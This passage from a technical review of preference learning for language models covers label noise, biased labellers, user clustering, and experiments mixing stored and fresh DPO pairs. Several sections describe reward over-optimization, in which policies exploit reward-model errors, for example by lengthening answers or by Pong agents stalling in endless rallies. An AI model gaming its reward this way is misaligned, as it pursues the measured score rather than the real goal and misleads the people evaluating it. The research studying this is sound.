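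Randomly replacing labels never made the stored data clearly harmful, even when 70% were replaced. Bayley and colleagues describe random replacement as uninformative feedback and flipping as systematic bias. But when there are only two options, a random replacement matches the original label half the time, so replacing 70% of the labels is the same as flipping 35%. Flipping at that rate did no harm either. The apparent difference between the two kinds of noise comes mostly from how errors are counted.

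#### Misalignment without added noise

A language model can also make consistent choices that differ from people's. In the earlier rater model, this resembles low knowledge $\lambda$, so a larger store does not fix it. On the travel survey, choices from the model Qwen 3 raised regret by 1.4% to 2.5% with no added noise. This increase is small, and with 10,000 choices it is within the margin of error. The paper's text describes steadily worse results as noise increased, but in its figures for 10,000 choices, the harm fell from 2.5% to 0.6% when half the labels were flipped. Random noise diluting a misleading signal could explain this fall, but the differences are too small to be sure.

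To explain when a store helps, Bayley and colleagues define a prior error:

$$B_0=\sqrt{(\theta_0-\theta)^\top A_0\,(\theta_0-\theta)}$$

Here $\theta_0$ contains the weights fitted to the language model's choices, and $\theta$ contains the true weights. The matrix $A_0$ measures how much information the store holds in each direction. If a weight is wrong by 0.1 and the store holds 100 units of information about it, that weight alone gives $B_0=1$. With 10,000 units it gives $B_0=10$, because the learner relies more heavily on the wrong value. Random flips raise $B_0$ roughly in proportion to $p$. A systematic difference between the language model's preferences and people's raises it even when $p=0$.

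Bayley and colleagues' sufficient condition for the store to help is that $B_0$ is smaller than its value without a store, which is the length of $\theta$. The condition compares two upper bounds on regret, so when it holds, the guarantee improves but the actual regret may not. They also do not estimate the length of $\theta$, which is probably well below their estimates of $B_0$ because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1. If so, the condition fails even on the vaccine survey, where the store clearly helped.

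The estimate worked better for ranking language models. Each cell below gives the estimated $B_0$, then the reduction in regret with 10,000 stored choices and no added noise.

| Language model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4; 11.5% | 56.2; 0.5% | 26.9; 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.2; 10.6% | 59.2; −1.4% | 28.2; 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.0; 9.5% | 57.1; 0.0% | 28.1; 2.6% |
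| Qwen 3 | 62.3; 7.1% | 56.9; 0.2% | 28.9; −2.5% |

Within each survey, a lower estimate always goes with a larger reduction, though the differences on immigration are within the margin of error. The estimates are not comparable across surveys, since an estimate of 62.3 goes with a benefit in the vaccine survey and one of 28.9 goes with harm in the travel survey. Bayley and colleagues also approximate $\theta$ by fitting it to the real survey answers, so a developer who had not yet collected any fresh comparisons could not calculate the estimates.

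The version of the language model also matters. Choices from an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave larger reductions on all three surveys than choices from a version about nine months newer.

### Several sources with small biases

Fresh labels can be biased as well. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that has no store and, in each of $T$ rounds, shows $M$ sources the same pair of trajectories. One trajectory comes from the learner's policy and the other from a fixed reference policy. The sources might be people, reward models or simple rules. Each source's chance of preferring the learner's trajectory can differ from the ideal chance, but these differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all rounds. (This $\omega$ is unrelated to the $\omega_i$ of MIN-UCB.)

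They measure regret in the chance of beating the reference policy. If the transitions are known and rewards are linear in $d$ features, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$d\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{M}}+\omega\right)$$

up to logarithms. More sources shrink only the first term. With 2,000 rounds and five sources, $\sqrt{T/M}$ is 20. An average bias of one percentage point gives $\omega=20$ as well, so at that point bias already matters as much as noise. With an average bias of five points, $\omega$ is 100 and adding more sources hardly helps.

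Shi and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference by a small margin of $\omega/T$ and the other ties with it, but every source answers at random. The total bias is at most $\omega$, and the labels carry no information about which action is better. In one of the two possible cases, any learner therefore chooses the wrong action about half the time, so its regret is of order $\omega$. If a source has a constant bias, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the regret that the theorem allows.

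A learner that averages the labels and ignores the bias can do far worse, with regret as high as order $\min\{\omega\sqrt T,T\}$. In the example with $\omega=20$, this is about 890, compared with 40 for $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, leaving out $d$ and constants. The algorithm prevents this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimate was very uncertain, because a biased label can change the estimate most there.

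If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, the bound gains a term that grows like $\sqrt T$ and does not shrink as $M$ increases, because all the sources label the same trajectory. Text generation avoids this term because its transitions are known. The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$, and its guarantee fails if the true $\omega$ is higher, just as MIN-UCB's does when $V$ is too small.

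### Borrowing comparisons from other people

Shi and colleagues treat any departure from one ideal rater as an error. When a developer wants to personalise a model, other people's preferences may mislead the learner even though they aren't wrong. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, study how to learn a good policy for one target user from stored comparisons by many users. Users in the same group share the same reward weights, but the learner isn't given the groups.

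Their algorithm for stored data works as follows:

1. It fits reward weights to each user's own comparisons and calculates how far those weights might be from the truth. This margin depends on the direction that the user's comparisons cover worst.
2. It links two users if the distance between their fitted weights, plus both margins, is below a threshold $\hat\gamma$.
3. It pools the target user's comparisons with those of all directly linked users and refits the weights.
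4. It chooses a policy pessimistically, as in the offline methods described earlier.

If the stored comparisons cover all directions reasonably well, the policy's gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_a}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\hat\gamma\sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pooled comparisons, $\eta$ is the fraction from users with different preferences, and $\lambda_a$ measures how well the comparisons cover the worst direction. With $N=10{,}000$, $\hat\gamma=0.2$ and $\eta=0.25$, the first term in the brackets is 0.01 and the second is 0.1. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of users reduces only the first. If $\hat\gamma$ is no larger than the smallest difference between groups, $\eta$ is zero and the second term vanishes, but the learner then links fewer users.

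The theorem's margins for step 1 are very wide. With ten features, 50 users, 90% confidence and $\hat\gamma=1$, even two users with identical fitted weights need about 400,000 well-spread comparisons each before the algorithm links them. A practical version needs narrower margins.

In the hybrid version, the learner can also collect fresh comparisons from the target user. For each one, it picks the prompt and pair of answers whose reward difference is most uncertain given the pooled data. Liu and colleagues prove that when a few poorly covered directions limit the result, one such comparison can be worth up to $d$ stored ones. This is because a chosen comparison can put nearly all its information into the directions the stored data covers least, whereas an ordinary stored comparison spreads its information over all $d$ directions. The fresh comparisons add no bias because they come from the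 target user.

The tests used synthetic data and preferences from the Reddit TL;DR summarisation dataset. With stored data only, the method's gap was 61% smaller than that of a method based on k-means clustering. The hybrid version started with 20% of the stored data and was then allowed 500 fresh comparisons. Its gap was 88% smaller than that of APO, an active method that learns from a single user, and 58% smaller than that of the same clustering method with fresh comparisons chosen at random. The comparison with random choice is more informative because it isolates the benefit of choosing the pairs well.

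The rule for linking users works worst for a new user, who most needs other people's data. With few comparisons, or none that test some feature, the new user has a wide margin and therefore no linked users. The hybrid version also fixes the links before it collects fresh comparisons, so the target user's new answers do not change whose data the learner uses. A developer could instead use some of the fresh comparisons to narrow the new user's margin and then form the links.

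## What do experiments on language models show about mixing old and new pairs?

The developer still has to decide whether to train on the old comparisons first, the new ones first, or both together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provided early evidence against relying on old data alone. In one test, it collected every comparison at the start of training. The agents' behaviour changed as they learned, and the reward model no longer fitted it. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, not from people.

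In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) repeatedly collected human comparisons of their latest models' answers and mixed them with their older, static set. They did this to correct reward models that were unreliable on high-scoring answers, where the old set had few examples. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit them with the first use of this iterated approach.

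Developers have since used stored pairs in different ways. Llama 2's developers kept training on old comparisons throughout. For Tülu 3 (2024), an openly documented family of models, developers generated a batch of fresh pairs before DPO training and added it to existing ones. Others train only on fresh pairs, or use stored pairs as a warm-up. Qwen3 (2025) is trained first on other models' responses and then on its own, but by imitation rather than from comparisons.

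### Who labels the fresh pairs?

Four studies from 2025 test parts of the developer's choice about how to mix stored and fresh pairs. Wolf and colleagues vary which rounds of comparisons the reward model learns from. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues) varies the order of stored and fresh pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues) varies the share of fresh pairs, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues) varies how up to date the answer-writing model is.

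| Study | Model in training | Labeller of the fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters |
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B, before any preference training | A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The reward model Athene-RM-8B for chat, an answer checker for maths |
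| Wolf and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million parameters | A reward model with 7 billion parameters |

Software labelled the fresh pairs in all four studies, so the results concern the benefit of sampling new answers, not of fresh human judgement. Each study also used the same source for its old and new labels, and Sun and colleagues relabelled their stored pairs with PairRM to ensure this. The studies therefore lack the mismatches that can make stored pairs harmful.

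### Stored pairs first, or fresh pairs first?

Sun and colleagues trained each model with DPO for two rounds. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, where several models had answered each prompt. For a fresh round, the current model wrote two answers to each of the same prompts, and PairRM picked the better one. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's.

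| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, fresh pairs raised Llama-3's win rate three times as much as stored pairs did. For Zephyr, fresh pairs raised the win rate less than half as much as stored pairs did. Phi-2 got worse with fresh pairs and hardly changed with stored ones.

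A developer who already owns the stored pairs can usefully compare training orders that need the same number of fresh labels. With one fresh round, Llama-3 and Zephyr both do best when they train on the stored pairs first and then on fresh pairs from the improved model. Llama-3 reaches 40.6% in this order, 36.4% in the reverse order and 34.0% without the stored pairs. Zephyr reaches 33.3%, 22.2% and 13.7%. Llama-3 does better still with two fresh rounds, but those need twice as many new labels. Phi-2 does best with no fresh pairs.

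Part of the advantage of two rounds over one may come from the extra training. Sun and colleagues also reset the reference policy to the current model before each round, which weakens the KL penalty. If each round finds the exact optimum for the same reward $r$, then

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

Two rounds at a KL strength of 0.01, the value used in these experiments, are then equivalent to one round at 0.005. This can't explain the difference between the two mixed orders, because both have two rounds.

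The developer's budget is also much smaller, at 2,000 labelled pairs compared with about 61,000 in each fresh round here.

### Why does the starting model matter?

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and rarely produces good answers, so diverse pairs help it most. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model produces good answers often enough to learn from comparing them, and the quality of the pairs matters more. On this account, Llama-3 starts in the second stage, Zephyr enters it after a round of training on the stored pairs, and Phi-2 stays in the first.

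Zephyr was also trained on a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3 and labelled by PairRM, to separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of who wrote the answers. The GPT-4 judge preferred Llama-3's answers to the better stored answers 59% of the time, after correction for length. The two answers in each Llama-3 pair were more alike than those in the stored pairs, as measured by the difference in their log probabilities during training.

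| Pairs | Gain for the initial Zephyr | Gain after one round on stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, from several models | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Written by Llama-3 | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Written by the current Zephyr | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

The first column fits the earlier point that a pair is informative only in the directions where its two answers differ, because answers from different models probably differ in more ways than two from the same model. The stored pairs produced more than twice the gain, even though their answers were worse than Llama-3's.

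The second column is weaker evidence for a change of stage, because the 3.0-point gain came from training on the same stored pairs a second time. Zephyr's first training on those pairs, after a fresh round, raised its win rate by 8.5 points. Llama-3 shows the same pattern, gaining 2.3 points from stored pairs it had not trained on and 0.1 from a repeat. Stored pairs may therefore become less useful partly because the model has already learned from them. The Llama-3 set also changes diversity and quality at once, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

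The weak models may also have trouble exploring, rarely writing the good answers that stored pairs from stronger models supply. Online DPO has the same problem when the KL penalty is weak. Sun and colleagues used only one KL strength, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the penalty causes the problem.

### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to decide between stored and fresh pairs before training:

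1. For each test prompt, take two answers from the current model and two from the store.
2. Let the preference model compare each of the current model's answers with each stored one.
3. If the current model wins more than half of these comparisons, train on fresh pairs. Otherwise train on stored pairs.

They used 2,000 prompts, which gives 8,000 comparisons, and estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass of training. The table shows the share that the current model won. (The paper's definition of the score has the two sides the wrong way round, but its algorithm and results agree with the description here.)

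| Model before the next round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| After stored pairs | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| After fresh pairs | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The test selects the better kind of pair in eight of these nine cases. It fails for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh pairs, where it selects fresh pairs even though stored pairs raised the win rate by 8.5 points and fresh pairs by 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to the lower quality of Zephyr's own answers. Zephyr had also not yet trained on the stored pairs, which the test does not account for.

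The test is also right in all six cases for two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and in eight of nine cases when SLiC-HF, another preference loss, replaces DPO. In the ninth, the test recommended fresh pairs, but Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when they followed stored ones.

The record of 22 correct choices out of 24 is weaker evidence than it appears. For the three weakest models under DPO, the results after stored and fresh pairs differ by 0.2 to 2.4 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 5% has a sampling error of up to 0.8 points, so the smallest differences could be noise, though all nine favour stored pairs. Also, only Zephyr ever crosses the 0.5 line, so a rule that gave strong models fresh pairs and weak models stored ones would do nearly as well.

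The theory behind the test is also loose. Sun and colleagues define an ideal text distribution in which better answers are more likely, and argue that the side with more wins is closer to it. But a model that always gave the same excellent answer to a given prompt would win all its comparisons while being far from that distribution. The test directly measures whether the model already writes better answers than the stored ones.

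That is still worth knowing, and a developer could measure it with human raters. About 100 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish a share of 0.40 from 0.50 at two standard errors, and about 160 are enough to distinguish 0.58 from 0.50. Each comparison is between an answer from the current model and a stored one, so the developer can also use the comparisons as training data.

### How many fresh pairs are enough?

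Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of the pairs in an existing set and left the rest unchanged. Their procedure, which closely follows Tülu 3's, is as follows:

1. For each selected prompt, the starting model writes eight answers.
2. The reward model scores them and picks the best.
3. That answer forms a pair with the stored preferred answer, and whichever of the two has the higher score becomes the preferred one.
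4. The new pair replaces the stored pair for that prompt.

A repeat of this experiment used two sets of stored pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answers in one set were better than those in the other. The results are averages over three training runs. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Stored preferred answers | Fresh share | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
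|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Better | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Better | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Worse | 0% | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Worse | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Worse | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

(The baseline for the worse set comes from another of the paper's experiments. The baseline printed beside the mixtures, 25.8 on AlpacaEval, appears to belong to a different set of stored pairs.)

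A 10% share of fresh pairs raises the AlpacaEval score by 4.9 points with the better store and by 1.0 with the worse one. Pan and colleagues conclude that fresh pairs amplify a good store but can't make up for a poor one. When scores are compared with the matching baseline, this holds only on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, the gain is 1.4 points with both stores, and on TruthfulQA, the score falls by nearly 2 points with both.

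Doubling the fresh share brings no further benefit, which is encouraging for a small budget, but even 10% of this set is about 4,200 prompts. For each prompt, a person comparing answers in pairs would need seven comparisons to find the best of eight fresh answers and one more to compare it with the stored answer. The developer's 2,000 comparisons would then cover 250 prompts, or 0.6% of the set.

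#### How current must the sampling model be?

Lanchantin and colleagues used no pairs from other models. The starting model wrote all the answers in their offline runs, and the current model wrote them in their online runs. In intermediate runs, they copied the trained model's weights to the sampling model only every few steps. For chat, they paired the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. For maths, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

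| Sampling model | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Updated every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Answers from an outdated version of the same model are less useful than recent ones, even though the same labeller judges both. For maths, updating the sampling model every 100 steps works as well as updating it every step. For chat, training was unstable with updates every 100 steps, and updating every 10 steps scored about 7 points below full online training on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Updating every five steps was enough on both benchmarks, with scores within the margin of error of full online training on Arena-Hard and a few points below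 it on AlpacaEval.

This matters for human labelling because raters need time to work through a batch. The chat runs used about 31 prompts per step, so updating every ten steps means batches of roughly 300 pairs. The developer could divide 2,000 comparisons into six or seven such batches. But the full runs lasted 1,500 steps, so they needed far more than 2,000 labels.

Fresh sampling can also waste prompts. If the current model's answers to a maths problem are all correct or all wrong, there is no correct and wrong answer to pair, so training skips the problem. In one set of runs, this removed roughly half of the maths problems in each batch. The model's choice of next word also became much less varied in the maths runs as online training went on. The learner gains little from comparing two nearly identical answers, so stored pairs from other models could be useful again late in training.

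### Can fresh answers help without new labels?

Pan and colleagues tested pairing stored good answers with fresh answers from the current model and assuming that the fresh ones are worse. They found that this is little more than imitating the stored answers.

The reason is visible in the gradient of the DPO loss. Early in training, or when $\beta$ is small, the model's implied chance of each outcome is close to one half, and the gradient is approximately

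$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla\log\pi(w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

where $w$ is a stored good answer and $l$ is a fresh one. The second average is exactly zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to one and so can't all rise together. What remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers. At the next order of approximation, the fresh answers contribute a weak KL penalty, which is the same job that HyPO gives to its unlabelled samples.

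On UltraFeedback, training with fresh rejected answers gave an AlpacaEval score of 37.6, while supervised fine-tuning on the same good answers gave 35.8. Ordinary DPO with stored rejected answers scored between 33.6 and 36.5. Replacing 10% of the pairs with fresh labelled ones gave 39.4, so most of the benefit of fresh answers here seems to require labels.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the preferred or the rejected answer in a stored pair has more effect on the trained model. When the rejected answer was the worst available, improving the preferred answer raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was the best available, changing the rejected answer moved the score by only 3 points. A developer who can clean up only part of an old set would therefore do better to start with the preferred answers.

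### Which comparisons should the reward model keep?

When a developer trains a separate reward model, the policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The learned reward then keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. This problem, called reward over-optimization, corresponds to the more dangerous error term in the mathematical identity from Xiong and colleagues.

Wolf and colleagues studied whether repeated rounds of comparisons prevent this. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answers 1,000 prompts twice, the large reward model labels the pairs, a new small reward model learns from the comparisons, and PPO trains the policy on it. They compared three ways of choosing the small model's training data:

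- only the latest 1,000 comparisons
- all comparisons so far, which makes 4,000 by the last round
- a fixed number, drawn equally from every round

After a single round, the true reward collapsed once the policy moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of around 200. By the fourth round, all three methods kept the true reward positive at high divergences. Using all comparisons gave the highest true reward, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still over-optimized somewhat.

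Keeping all the comparisons helps largely because it provides more data. In the fourth round, the full set is four times as large as the other two. Of those two equal-sized sets, the one with three-quarters of its comparisons from earlier rounds did at least as well as the one with only the latest, so comparisons from earlier models kept most of their value for training a reward model. However, the earlier models were previous versions of the same small policy, and the labeller never changed. Stored comparisons from someone else's model and raters could lose value faster.

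Keeping old reward models can partly replace keeping the old comparisons. Averaging the scores of the models from all rounds was no better than using the latest model when the models had 70 million parameters, but by the fourth round, averaging models with 160 million parameters approached the result of pooling the data. This complements the work on transferring from old reward models, although all the models here had learned from the same labeller.

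#### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the policy from its original supervised version in each round, while keeping all the comparisons. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had over-optimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Starting from a blend of earlier policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

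Sun and colleagues always continued training from the previous round's model, and Llama-3 still improved in every two-round DPO run. They used much larger models and a different training method, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer who continues from the last model should at least keep the earlier version and compare the new one with it.

Over-optimization also appears in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. Chat training made answers longer because the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, so the researchers corrected for length when selecting the final model. The same training reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Chat benchmark scores improved throughout, so checking only those would have missed the loss.

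The order of training affects how much of an old skill a model keeps. A model trained on maths and then on chat scored 33.3% on Math500, compared with 58.7% after maths alone. A model trained on both together scored 57.3% and still did much better at chat than the starting model. So if the old comparisons cover skills that the new ones don't, it is safer to mix some old pairs into the final round than to finish on new pairs only. Sun and colleagues' best mixed order does finish on new pairs only, but they measured only chat performance.

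### Where the theory is still ahead of the experiments

In these studies, fresh pairs improved the more capable models more than stored or outdated pairs did, and part of this benefit did not require sampling from the newest model at every step. For weaker models, stored pairs from other models worked better. These results broadly agree with the two-stage scheme of Zhao and colleagues, except that the scheme refits to all the comparisons at the end, whereas Sun and colleagues trained on one kind of pair at a time. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues compared training in sequence with pooling the same stored and fresh pairs in one DPO loss.

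The strongest prediction is that pairs from the reference policy lose most of their value for exploration as the KL penalty weakens. Sun and colleagues used a KL strength of 0.01, Pan and colleagues 0.1, and Wolf and colleagues 0.0001. None of them repeated the mixing experiment at several strengths, and comparing results across the studies can't test the prediction because their labellers score rewards on different scales.

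The learners in these experiments sample answers to ordinary prompts and label them, with no measure of uncertainty and no exploration bonus. They don't choose fresh pairs for what those pairs would add to the stored ones, although such choices produced much of the hybrid learner's advantage in the example with 100 features. HPO has an exploration bonus, but its paper reports tests only in a simulated bandit.

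How many old comparisons it takes to match the value of one new comparison is also unknown. Estimating this would require varying the number of old pairs and the number of new pairs separately. Pan and colleagues vary only the share of new pairs within a set of fixed size, and Wolf and colleagues draw a fixed-size sample equally from every round. Both also rely on a labeller that applies the same standard to every pair, so their experiments can't measure how much less an old human label may be worth than a new one.
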